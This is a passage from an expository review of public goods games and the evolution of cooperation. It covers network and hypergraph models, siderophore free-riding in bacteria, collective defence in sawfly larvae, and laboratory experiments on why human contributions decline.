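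Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Only the fully connected ones, in which every group is the whole population, rule out cooperation at every r. About 99 percent of the networks have a critical value of 30 or less. That limit is lenient, because groups in these networks have at most eight members, so every player gains by contributing once r is above 8.

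Wang and Su found that in pairwise donation games, no network of this size favors cooperation under two of their three copying rules, and more than half do not under the third, the death-birth rule. They attribute the difference from the public goods game partly to players in that game getting back a share of their own contribution. Contributors get nothing back in the donation game or the others-only game.

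Among larger random networks, cooperation was easier when players had fewer neighbors and, mainly under the death-birth rule, when a player's neighbors were often neighbors of one another. In four real-world networks, the critical value of r was always higher than the average number of neighbors. One of them, a network of alliances among 16 New Guinea tribes, has an average of 7.25 neighbors and a critical value between about 13 and 17, depending on the details of the model. Cooperation in random groups of eight from a population of 16 would need an r above 15, so this network offers cooperators little or no advantage. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

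### Fixed groups and the return to N

In a network of neighbors, groups follow from who is connected to whom. A hypergraph specifies the groups directly, as a list of who belongs to which. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, studied large populations in which every player belongs to the same number of groups, g, and all groups have N members. They also assume weak selection, and they use the death-birth rule. For the linear game in groups of two or three, selection favors cooperation if

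r > Ng/(g + 1).

The formula follows from assortment. Strategies spread between groupmates, so a cooperator meets on average one more cooperator than a defector does across all its games, or 1/g more per game. Cooperators gain if this advantage is larger than N/r − 1, the condition for assortment in any linear game, and solving for r gives the formula. The same steps apply to larger groups, because Sheng and colleagues proved the corresponding rule for donation games in groups of any size.

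| Groups per player (g) | Critical r for N = 3 | Critical r for N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 4.95 |

As players join more groups, the threshold rises towards N, its value in a large well-mixed population. A player who belongs to more groups makes more contributions, but the advantage from assortment is still only one extra cooperator in total. Fixed groups therefore help cooperators most when each player belongs to only a few. Sheng and colleagues simulated 93 players who each belonged to two groups of three, and the results agreed with the predicted threshold of 2.

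## Free riding measured in bacteria and insects

The models take the contribution c and the multiplication factor r as given. In a living population, biologists first have to find out whether a trait has the payoffs of a public goods game. Microbiologists usually compare two strains that are genetically identical except that one makes a useful product and the other does not. *Microbial Primer* (2024), a short guide to cooperation in bacteria, predicts that the producers should do better when the strains grow separately, but that the non-producers should do better when they grow together, because they use the product without spending resources to make it.

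The first result means that r is greater than 1, and the second that the within-group gap c is greater than zero. If both hold, a mixture should grow less the more non-producers it contains. None of these results shows that r is below N, but this hardly matters in a well-stirred culture, where all the cells share one pool and defectors outgrow cooperators at any r. The strains of *E. coli* that Chuang and colleagues engineered met all three conditions, but products that bacteria make in nature are a harder test of the model.

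### Siderophores as a public good

Most of the evidence concerns iron. Almost every organism needs it, but where there is oxygen, most iron barely dissolves. Many bacteria therefore release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron tightly. Any cell with a matching receptor can take up the loaded molecule, whether or not it made it. A strain that has lost the ability to make a siderophore but kept the receptor can get iron by using the siderophores that other cells make. Microbiologists call such strains cheats, and they correspond to defectors in the public goods game.

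*Pseudomonas* bacteria make pyoverdine, the best-studied siderophore. Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, estimate that making it uses about 15 percent of the energy needed to build a *P. aeruginosa* cell.

Experimenters make siderophores necessary by adding a chemical that binds the iron in the growth medium. O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, grew six cultures of producers, six of a mutant that makes neither of the species' two siderophores, and six equal mixtures of the two. After 24 hours, the producers had grown faster than the non-producers in separate cultures but more slowly in the mixtures.

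O'Brien and colleagues measured relative fitness as a ratio of growth rates. A strain's growth rate is the natural logarithm of its final density divided by its starting density. Another common measure, v, needs only the strains' shares of the population. If the share of non-producers goes from y₁ to y₂,

v = y₂(1 − y₁) / (y₁(1 − y₂)).

If non-producers rise from 50 to 60 percent of a culture, the ratio of non-producers to producers grows by a factor of v = 1.5. Under the replicator equation, this ratio grows at the constant rate c if growth rate is the payoff and the whole culture shares one pool. After time t, v is then e^(ct), so dividing the natural logarithm of v by t gives an estimate of c.

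### Non-producers at different starting shares

In the linear game, v does not depend on how common non-producers are at the start. Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012), in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, tested different starting shares of non-producers in the soil bacterium *P. fluorescens*. They made the non-producers by knocking out a gene for making pyoverdine, then grew them for 48 hours, about six generations, alone and with producers. The share of non-producers rose both when they started as half of the culture and when they started as one cell in 10,000. Non-producers reduced the producers' growth in the even mixture, but when they started as one cell in 10,000, the producers grew about as well as they did alone.

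The result changed over a longer period, when Morgan and colleagues moved 1 percent of each culture to fresh medium every two days for about 40 generations. Non-producers that started at 0.1 percent or less became rarer, while those that were common at the start spread.

The researchers attribute the result to adaptation to the growth medium, which was new to the bacteria, rather than to iron. Mutations that improved growth in the medium gave a larger advantage than not making pyoverdine. Such a mutation is most likely to arise in the more numerous strain, and that strain then spreads. Morgan and colleagues illustrate their model with 500,000 cells and a 1 in 100,000 chance per cell of a helpful mutation. If 90 percent of the cells are producers, only the producers get a helpful mutation about 60 percent of the time, and only the non-producers get one about 0.4 percent of the time. In the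 experiment, adding a virus that attacks the bacteria, so that they had to keep evolving resistance, further reduced the success of non-producers.

This effect protects whichever strain is already common, so it can keep out producers as well as non-producers. Morgan and colleagues think it may help explain why non-producers are scarce in nature. They cite a survey of *P. aeruginosa* that found only eight non-producers among 345 strains.

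Producers can also evolve to contribute less. O'Brien and colleagues kept producers for about 190 generations, either without non-producers or outnumbered by them nine to one. The researchers repeatedly pooled the six cultures in each population and started new ones from single colonies of producers, so the most productive cultures supplied most of the founders. Producers that had evolved among non-producers did better alongside them than producers that had evolved without them. They made less siderophore and more pyocyanin, a toxin that can also make iron soluble. The model does not include such changes, because its cooperators always contribute the same c.

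### The cost depends on what is scarce

Pyoverdine consists mainly of carbon and nitrogen. Using a computer model of the cell's metabolism, Sexton and Schuster found that making pyoverdine slows growth if carbon or nitrogen is the nutrient in shortest supply. If cells run short of phosphorus, sulfur or iron first, they have carbon and nitrogen to spare, and making pyoverdine does not slow their growth until they make a great deal of it.

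They tested this prediction with *P. aeruginosa* and a mutant that cannot make pyoverdine, starting with batch cultures, in which cells live off a fixed supply of nutrients. The mutant could not grow alone. When mixed with producers, it grew at the same rate as they did, whether carbon or phosphorus was scarce. However, conditions in a batch culture change as cells use up nutrients and pyoverdine builds up, and producers can reuse old pyoverdine instead of making more.

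Sexton and Schuster therefore switched to a chemostat, a vessel through which fresh medium flows at a constant rate. A strain had to grow at 0.2 per hour to keep up with the outflow. When carbon was scarce, producers grew at 0.181 per hour and non-producers at 0.210. When phosphorus was scarce, neither strain had a significant advantage, although the producers released about as much pyoverdine as when carbon was scarce.

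With growth rate as the payoff, c is therefore about 0.029 per hour when carbon is scarce, which doubles the ratio of non-producers to producers every day. When phosphorus is scarce, c is close to zero, so free riding gives almost no advantage. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, had already found that cooperators became more common as resource supply increased, because cooperation reduced their fitness less. This held for siderophore production in *P. aeruginosa* and biofilm formation in *P. fluorescens*.

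The advantage of defectors also depends on the cooperators' other genes. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* (2026) describes competitions between cooperators and defectors, which were mutants lacking LasR, a protein that controls the release of shared protein-digesting enzymes. The usual laboratory strain has a defect in another gene, *mexS*. When the researchers repaired this gene in the cooperators, the defectors gained a larger advantage over them at every starting proportion tested.

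In the carbon-limited chemostat, non-producers rose to about 95 percent of the population and then stopped increasing, and the total density did not fall. The linear game predicts neither result. The steady density suggests that a small minority of producers supplied enough pyoverdine for everyone, so the returns had leveled off. Sexton and Schuster offer two explanations for why producers survived. As pyoverdine becomes scarcer, iron may replace carbon as the limiting nutrient, and making pyoverdine then no longer reduces a cell's fitness. Or producers may keep some of their pyoverdine for themselves.

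These results also make earlier experiments harder to interpret. Most of them used batch cultures in media whose exact composition is unknown, such as King's B, which Morgan and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both used. Sexton and Schuster conclude that non-producers do not consistently have an advantage in such cultures, and that any advantage is often marginal. An estimate of c from one medium is therefore of little use for predicting c in another, and even less for predicting it in soil or an infected lung.

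### Goods that are partly private

The basic model can include a product that producers partly keep. Suppose they retain a fraction s of the benefit from their own contribution, and only the rest goes into the pool. Without the endowment, the payoffs in a group with k cooperators are

defector: (1 − s)rkc/N

cooperator: (1 − s)rkc/N + src − c

If producers keep a fraction s of what they make, the payoff gap between them and non-producers in the same group shrinks from c to c(1 − sr). Producers that keep 1 percent therefore do better than non-producers in their own group once r exceeds 100, however many cells share the pool. The two types can also coexist when returns level off, because the retained part helps producers little while iron is plentiful but a lot when producers are rare and iron is scarce. Sexton and Schuster cite earlier work in which keeping as little as 1 percent could lead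 to coexistence.

A product can also be private because non-producers lack the means to use it. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) studied a species that makes two siderophores, ornibactin and pyochelin. They grew strains that make one or both alongside a mutant that makes neither. The table shows which strain won when iron was scarce.

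| Siderophores the competitor makes | Original non-producer | Non-producer with an added receptor gene |
|---|---|---|
| Ornibactin and pyochelin | Wins | Wins |
| Pyochelin only | Wins | Wins |
| Ornibactin only | Loses | Wins |

The genes for making ornibactin and the gene for its receptor are in the same operon, a block of genes that a cell reads together. Deleting one of the genes for making ornibactin also reduced the activity of the receptor gene, so the mutant saved the resources needed to make ornibactin but could hardly take it up. Sathe and colleagues confirmed this by giving the mutant a separate copy of the receptor gene, which allowed it to outcompete the producers. With plenty of iron, the original mutant and the producers did equally well.

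Even with pyochelin, non-producers did not always win. They did better the more common they were, and lost to the pyochelin-only strain when they started below 10 percent. In earlier work on *P. aeruginosa*, by contrast, non-producers of pyoverdine did best when rare. If the advantage of being common also holds outside the laboratory, non-producers of pyochelin may be unable to invade a population of producers.

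### Free riders from soil and ponds

Experiments with laboratory mutants show that free riding can be advantageous, but not whether it occurs in nature. For *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (2017), Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues collected 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* from eight soil and eight pond communities on a university campus in Zurich. About 9 percent made less than 5 percent as much pyoverdine as laboratory strains do, and these strains occurred in 14 of the 16 communities. Production in the others ranged from low to very high, so the game's two strategies simplify a continuous range.

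Butaitė and colleagues then chose eight non-producers from different communities and grew each with two producers from its own community, one whose pyoverdine it could use and one whose pyoverdine it could not. When grown alone, the non-producers grew worse than the producers. In competition, they beat four of the eight producers whose pyoverdine they could use and lost to all eight of the others. Pyoverdine that a strain cannot take up often harms it, probably because it binds iron that the strain then cannot use.

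The 16 producers made 11 different types of pyoverdine, and many strains had receptors of several kinds. A natural community may therefore contain several overlapping pools of shared pyoverdine, and a type that is a public good for one strain can harm another. These strains also differ in many other genes, so the competitions do not isolate the cost of pyoverdine the way a comparison with a single mutant does. The four non-producers that lost despite using their rival's pyoverdine may have had poorly matching receptors, or their rivals may have poisoned them.

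In *Context-dependent siderophore exploitability shapes microbial community structure*, Krüger, Paik and colleagues (2026) grew *E. coli*, which releases the siderophore enterobactin, with *Corynebacterium glutamicum*, a free rider that makes no siderophore. When iron was scarce, *C. glutamicum* grew only if *E. coli* could make enterobactin, but it never took over. On plates with densely packed cells, the two species ended up covering about equal areas from most starting ratios. In chambers that held a single layer of cells, *C. glutamicum* settled at about 70 percent.

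Krüger and colleagues attribute the balance to unequal access. *E. coli*, the producer, reached half of its maximum growth response at 0.296 micromolar enterobactin, while *C. glutamicum* needed 0.744 micromolar. The producer therefore benefits more from the same amount, whereas in the public goods game everyone gets an equal share. In their mathematical model, a free rider with better access can cause the producers to collapse, and a very high affinity for enterobactin eventually harms the free rider too. A third species, *Pseudomonas putida*, used the enterobactin but also released pyoverdine, which neither of the others could use and which restricted their iron supply.

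### What r would be

Reviews such as *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (2021) describe cooperation among microbes as a public goods game with a multiplication factor, r, but experimenters seldom measure r. Sexton and Schuster's carbon-limited chemostat allows a rough estimate. Non-producers could not grow in this medium without pyoverdine, and they grew at 0.21 per hour with it. If making pyoverdine lowers a cell's growth rate by 0.029 per hour, the benefit to each cell is about seven times the cost, so r is about 7 when every cell is a producer.

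When only one cell in 20 was a producer, the population was as dense as before, so each producer supported 20 times as many cells. If the cost stayed the same, r would then be about 145. Both values of r are tiny compared with the billions of cells in the vessel, so almost nothing would return to a producer through the pool. r also changes about twentyfold with the share of producers, so it cannot be treated as a constant.

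*Why do bacteria regulate public goods by quorum sensing?* (2015) proposes a way to measure both the benefit and the cost of a public good. To find the benefit, an experimenter would add different amounts of the product to a chemostat of non-producers and record their growth. To find the cost, the experimenter would vary the output of a producing strain. This would show the shape of the returns as well as their size. The group size N would still be unknown outside a stirred vessel, where it depends on how far the product spreads before a cell takes it up.

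### Sawfly larvae and the size of the group

Group members are easier to count in insects than in bacteria. Larvae of the pine sawfly *Neodiprion sertifer* live in groups on pine branches, and when a predator attacks, some of them release a sticky, resin-rich fluid from their mouths. The fluid from several larvae forms a barrier that also protects those that release none. Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence*, tested whether this protection depends on group size.

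Researchers arranged wild larvae into groups of 5 and 20. In half of the groups, they made the larvae release their fluid and wiped it away, then repeated this twice the next day. They placed one group of each of the four kinds near the trails of each of ten wood ant nests and counted the survivors after seven hours. Overall, larvae survived less well in groups whose fluid had been removed than in intact groups, and the difference was greater in the small groups.

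The linear game does not predict this pattern, because its gain from full cooperation either stays the same or rises as groups grow. Van Meyel and colleagues suggest that in a small group, each larva faces a higher risk of attack and each contribution makes more difference. Intact larvae in the large groups were also less likely to release fluid, so depletion took less away from those groups.

A second experiment tested how larvae adjust their contributions to group size. Van Meyel and colleagues raised siblings from 16 families in groups of 3, 10 and 20, and simulated an attack on each group. Larvae in groups of three were more likely to release fluid than those in the larger groups, but the number of larvae releasing it per group did not differ significantly. One would expect this if a few defenders are enough, as in a threshold game. Unlike the model's players, the larvae do not have fixed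 strategies.

Because all the larvae in a group received the same treatment, the ant experiment resembles growing two strains separately. It shows what a group loses without defense, but not whether a free rider does better than its groupmates. *Direct and indirect benefits of cooperation in collective defense against predation* (2026) tested mixed groups, in which either 30 or 80 percent of the larvae could still release their defensive fluid. Larvae survived better in groups with more defenders, but being able to release fluid also improved a larva's own chances, however many others could do so. Defenders therefore survived better than the free riders in their group, whereas in the public goods game defectors do better than the cooperators in their group. The fluid's benefit seems to be partly private, because it gives extra protection to the larva that releases it.

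The same study found that groups in the wild often consist of full siblings. With a relatedness of one half, cooperation spreads in the linear game if r exceeds 1.67 in groups of five or 1.90 in groups of 20. One half is only a rough figure for sawflies, because males develop from unfertilized eggs, so relatedness differs between brothers and sisters.

Whether r is that high is unknown. Earlier experiments had found that larvae grow less if they lose their fluid repeatedly. But Van Meyel and colleagues found no difference in development time, pupal weight or number of eggs between larvae that released fluid when attacked and those that did not, possibly because all the larvae had unlimited food. r can't be calculated from these experiments because they found no loss in growth or egg number to compare with the gain in survival.

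## Contributions in experiments with people

When economists run the public goods game with people, they choose the group size N and the multiplication factor r, which biologists have to estimate for bacteria and larvae. The economists have to find out how players respond.

In the standard laboratory game, each player receives tokens in every round and decides in private how many to put into the pool. The experimenters tell the players the result after each round, and the game often lasts ten rounds or more. At the end, the experimenters exchange the players' tokens for money. Some experimenters keep the same groups throughout. Others reshuffle the groups after every round, which makes it nearly impossible to reward or punish anyone for an earlier contribution. Since r is below N, a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing in a single round.

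Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Players contributed an average of 49 percent of their endowment in the first round, within the 40 to 50 percent that experimenters usually report. Contributions then fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round, which would bring them to about 27 percent by the tenth round.

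Researchers have argued for decades about why contributions decline. One explanation is that many players start out confused about the payoffs and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. The other is that most players are willing to contribute if others do, and reduce their contributions when others give less than they expected.

### Learning which choice pays

A player who contributes one more token always loses 1 − r/N, the net cost of contributing. But the player's payoff also depends on what the others give, and if they happen to give more in the same round, it may rise anyway. Burton-Chellew and West therefore asked how much of the range of a player's possible payoffs depends on the player's own choice. With the endowment set to 1, they define this influence as

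(1 − r/N) / ((1 − r/N) + (r/N)(N − 1)).

The first term is the most that a player can lose by contributing, and (r/N)(N − 1) is the most that the other members can add. A player in a group of three with r/N = 0.4 has an influence of 43 percent. Doubling r/N to 0.8 reduces the influence to 11 percent, and enlarging the group to 12 while keeping r/N at 0.4 reduces it to 12 percent. If people learn from their own payoffs, contributions should fall fastest where influence is high.

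To test this, Burton-Chellew and West asked 216 participants in Oxford to put virtual coins into a "black box" that returned an uncertain number of coins. The box was really a public goods game, and its returns seemed random because they depended on the other players' contributions. When the researchers later asked what the experiment had been about, at most five participants mentioned anything social, and more than half mentioned risk, gambling or investment.

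Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, repeated the experiment but replaced the other players with computers that contributed at random. They found no significant difference in how fast people learned. They also let some participants continue for 40 rounds in the two games with little influence.

| Group size N | r/N | Influence | Contribution in round 16, human groups | Contribution in round 40, computer groupmates |
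|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 15% | – |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 50% | 31% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 52% | 27% |

People who did not know that their coins could help anyone began by contributing about as much as players in ordinary games, and where learning was easy, their contributions declined similarly. In the two harder games, participants showed no detectable learning after 16 rounds but some after 40.

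The 237 published games showed the same pattern. Contributions fell more slowly when groups were larger or r/N was higher, and influence predicted the speed of the decline better than N and r/N did as separate variables. Burton-Chellew and West also tried models in which players dislike unfair outcomes, or are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good, but none fitted nearly as well. The comparison uses group averages from different laboratories, so it cannot show what any individual player learned.

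Ten other games had r above N, so contributing everything was best for both the player and the group. The 255 participants started by contributing 66 percent of their endowment on average, and contributions rose faster where influence was greater. Altruists who understood the payoffs would have contributed everything from the start. Spite, which Saijo and Nakamura suggested for such games, could explain the low start, but learning explains both the low start and the rise.

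### Contributing less than others do

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave 140 students in Zurich two tasks. In one, each student filled in a table of how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. The students had a reason to answer truthfully, because the table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. In the other task, they played ten rounds with r/N = 0.4 in groups that changed every round, and before each round they estimated what the others would contribute.

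Judging by their tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 percent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever others gave. Another 12 percent raised their contributions as others gave more, but only up to a point, and then lowered them. The remaining 10 percent fitted no pattern. Most conditional cooperators were imperfect, because they gave somewhat less than the others did.

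This shortfall is enough to produce a decline even without free riders. On average, the contribution in a student's table was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for every token that the others gave on average. If everyone follows this average table and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions fall from 8 tokens, the students' actual average, to 4.4, 2.8 and 2.1 tokens in the next three rounds and level off near 1.7.

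Real contributions fell more slowly, by about 0.64 tokens per round. Fischbacher and Gächter traced the difference to beliefs, which adjusted only gradually. Students' estimates for the next round were roughly a weighted average of what the others had contributed in the last round (42 percent) and their own previous estimate (57 percent). A simulation that combined this rule with the students' individual tables followed the actual decline closely. Giving every simulated player the same average table changed the result little except in the last rounds. When simulated players instead contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed constant, so pessimism alone did not cause the decline.

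### Evidence against each explanation

Fischbacher and Gächter point to an experiment by James Andreoni, published in 1988, in which contributions recovered when the experimenter restarted the game. Players who had simply learned that contributing is a mistake should not have forgotten it during the break. In their own experiment, Fischbacher and Gächter also made sure that every student had answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly before it began.

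Correct answers to such questions may not show that participants understand the game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used the same payoffs and published instructions with 616 participants in Lausanne. Before the main game, each participant played one round with three computers, knowing that the contributions would benefit nobody else. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment.

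In the main game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin put people in fixed groups of four for nine rounds and varied what they saw after each round. Some saw only their own earnings, some only what the others had contributed, some both and some neither. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent, or 3.6 points per round, among those who saw only their earnings. Contributions fell from 47 to 29 percent, or 1.9 points per round, among those who saw only what the others had contributed.

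Adding earnings to information about contributions also made the decline faster. A player who understands the game can work out the earnings from the contributions, so adding them should have made no difference. Seeing others' contributions alone did not make the decline significantly faster than seeing nothing. The condition in which players saw nothing was the smallest, with 21 groups of four, so disappointment with others may still have had a modest effect.

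At the end, only a quarter of participants knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others do. Slightly more than half said that it does, close to the 55 percent whom Fischbacher and Gächter classed as conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that "conditional cooperation" may often result from the mistaken belief that matching the others earns more. Participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to give to the computers. But nearly half of those who answered correctly also gave something to the computers in a second test after the game, so misunderstanding the payoffs cannot be the only reason for such gifts.

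Fischbacher and Gächter's account also depends on preferences staying the same while beliefs change. They found similar tables whether students filled them in before or after the ten rounds. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, instead asked for a complete set of conditional choices in every round. Their 134 students played in changing pairs, and each could send the other 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. In the first round, two thirds chose some form of conditional cooperation.

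Of the students who began by matching the other player exactly, fewer than a third still chose this strategy most often in the last five rounds. Of those who began by giving nothing in every case, 77 percent kept to that strategy. Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, and hardly anyone moved in the opposite direction. Changing beliefs about the other player cannot explain this, because a conditional strategy already specifies a response to every possible choice by the other player. The students may have learned which strategies earned more, or they may have become less willing to cooperate after meeting defectors.

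Learning and conditional behavior are compatible explanations for the usual decline in contributions, and the evidence supports a role for both. Experiments that vary the information players receive provide stronger evidence for learning. A recent experiment with unequal players shows that conditional behavior matters more when the same players meet repeatedly and can gain by keeping each other's cooperation.

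### Pairs and groups with unequal players

Wang and colleagues, who studied the pairs with endowments of 36 and 12 described earlier, tested their predictions on more than 1,600 students in Beijing. In the linear game, partners stayed together for 20 to 25 rounds. They didn't know which round would be the last, which made it harder to defect safely in it. Pairs with equal endowments and equal multipliers contributed about 70 percent of their endowments, and their contributions stayed roughly level instead of falling. Players' contributions depended strongly on what their partners had given in the previous round.

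Unequal endowments lowered contributions unless the richer player also had the higher multiplier. In that case pairs again contributed about 70 percent, and both partners gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds. When the richer player had the lower multiplier, contributions were about 55 percent and both gave everything in only 18.3 percent of rounds. This agrees with the prediction that a richer player with the lower multiplier cannot gain from full cooperation.

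In groups of four equal players, contributions did decline. The contrast fits the argument from the first section that reciprocity works best in pairs.

Wang and colleagues also ran threshold games, in which each player received a fixed reward if the effective contributions reached half of the group's maximum. In these games, unequal endowments always reduced the group's total payoff, even if the richer player was more productive. Many pairs with unequal endowments missed or overshot the threshold in the early rounds. The researchers think partners disagreed about whether fairness meant giving equal amounts or equal proportions of their endowments.

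### The effects of r/N and of group size

The experiments in Isaac and Walker's *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988) did not support an effect of group size alone. Larger groups contributed less when the increase in size also lowered r/N.

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies with 711 groups. Contributions were higher when r/N was higher, when players could communicate and when groups stayed together. They were lower when endowments were unequal and when participants had played before, as one would expect if people learn. Asking players beforehand what they expected others to give also lowered contributions, so measuring beliefs may itself change how people play.

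Gächter and Marino Fages studied why r/N affects contributions. They tested 936 people in groups of three and nine, and 600 more in groups of three and 30. Everyone filled in a contribution table and then played a single round. The mix of free riders and conditional cooperators was similar across group sizes and values of r/N. Beliefs and contributions rose with r/N but not with group size. People therefore seem to give more at a higher r/N mainly because they expect others to give more. Because the game lasted one round, learning from earlier payoffs could not have produced this difference.

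The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups, in which one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, would fail to provide public goods. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play together for ten rounds. Even with an r/N of only 0.02 or 0.04, groups of 60 and 100 provided the good much as small groups do. At a given r/N, groups of 100 contributed more than groups of 60. Contributions were much lower at an r/N of 0.02 than at 0.04, although the net cost of giving a token was only slightly higher (0.98 instead of 0.96).

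Weimann and colleagues attribute this to how easily players notice that everyone gains from cooperation. They measure this ease by the distance between r/N and 1/N, the value at which cooperation begins to benefit the group. A second series of experiments supported their explanation. The next table lists this distance for their first series, together with Burton-Chellew and West's measure of influence.

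| Group size N | r/N | r | Distance of r/N from 1/N | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 45% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.023 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.010 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.030 | 20% |

Among the large groups, a greater distance always comes with less influence. Slower learning and a more visible benefit from cooperation would therefore favor the same groups, and the first series cannot separate the two. Influence may be the better explanation in one respect, because its value for the groups of eight falls among those for the large groups, while the distance is more than four times as great. However, influence does not explain contributions in the first round, when players have not yet learned anything.

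Other experiments suggest that the effect of group size depends on r/N. According to Gächter and Marino Fages, earlier work found that larger groups contribute more when r/N is low, but the effect disappears or reverses when r/N is high.

### Learning in an hour and selection over generations

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, and players' earnings don't affect how many children they have, so the experiments cannot test the model as an account of genetic evolution. They are relevant to the model's other interpretation, in which strategies spread because people copy those who earn more.

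Contributions fell in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment even though players never saw what their groupmates earned, so the usual decline does not require copying higher earners. People who learn from their own payoffs behave more like the introspective players in finite-population models, except that they have to find out by trial and error what another choice would earn them.

The two kinds of learning nevertheless share a formula. Under proportional imitation in random groups from a large population, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks each generation at a rate equal to the net cost divided by the largest possible payoff difference. This rate equals the quantity Burton-Chellew and West call influence. Both models therefore predict a slower decline in larger groups, even if r/N stays constant.

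The predicted speed is wrong, however. With an influence of 43 percent and one revision per round, proportional imitation would reduce cooperation from 46 percent to well under 1 percent in 16 rounds, but contributions in the black box fell only to 15 percent. Where influence was 11 or 12 percent, the formula predicts a clear decline within 16 rounds, but the participants showed none.

Showing players what their groupmates earned made contributions fall faster in the 237 games, and players' influence over their own payoffs then had less effect on the rate of decline. This fits the models in which players copy members of their own group, where the multiplication factor r does not affect the decline.

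### How people copy one another

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) set out to measure the rule people follow when they change strategy. They divided 400 students into groups of 16 and arranged each group on a virtual lattice, where every student had four neighbors. In each of 25 rounds, each student either cooperated or defected with all four. In each pairing, a cooperator gave up 10 cents so that the neighbor received 30. Students could see their neighbors' choices and earnings.

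At first, 62 percent of decisions agreed with the rule of imitating the best earner in the neighborhood, and this share rose to about 85 percent by the end. Such agreement is weak evidence of copying because there are only two choices, so a random decision often agrees with the rule by chance, as *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* cautions about a similar experiment. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* adds that a defector is almost always the best earner nearby, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating, whatever their reason.

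The students were more likely to adopt a neighbor's strategy the further ahead that neighbor was, and on average their behavior followed a Fermi rule with a strength of about 1.2. If payoffs are in euros, a student would copy a neighbor who had earned 50 cents more about 65 percent of the time, and one who had earned 50 cents less about 35 percent of the time. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. These figures support the general form of the imitation models, but Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, found little or no evidence in earlier studies that people in such games copy more successful opponents.

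Students also changed strategy when all four neighbors had made the same choice as they had, which left no other strategy to copy. In these cases, cooperators switched to defection 28 percent of the time and defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. This is about one spontaneous change in four decisions, far more than models with rare mutation assume. For a population of Z = 16, their threshold of 1/Z² is one in 256.

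With so much spontaneous switching, fixed neighbors did not help cooperation. Cooperation began at about 70 percent and then declined similarly whether students kept the same neighbors or received new ones each round. No stable clusters of cooperators formed, although such clusters sustain cooperation in the lattice models. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline with simulated players who either imitated their best neighbor or chose at random, with random choices becoming rarer over time.

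Copying makes even less sense when players differ, because a strategy that works well for a rich player may not work well for a poor one. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* gives a similar reason for using introspection when players have different partners. Wang and colleagues also used introspection to model their unequal pairs. Their simulated players responded to the partner's last contribution and disliked giving a larger or smaller proportion of their endowment than the partner did. The simulations came close to the observed results in most treatments of the linear game. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the strength of that dislike to fit the same data, so the agreement shows that introspection can describe how the students played, not that they learned this way.
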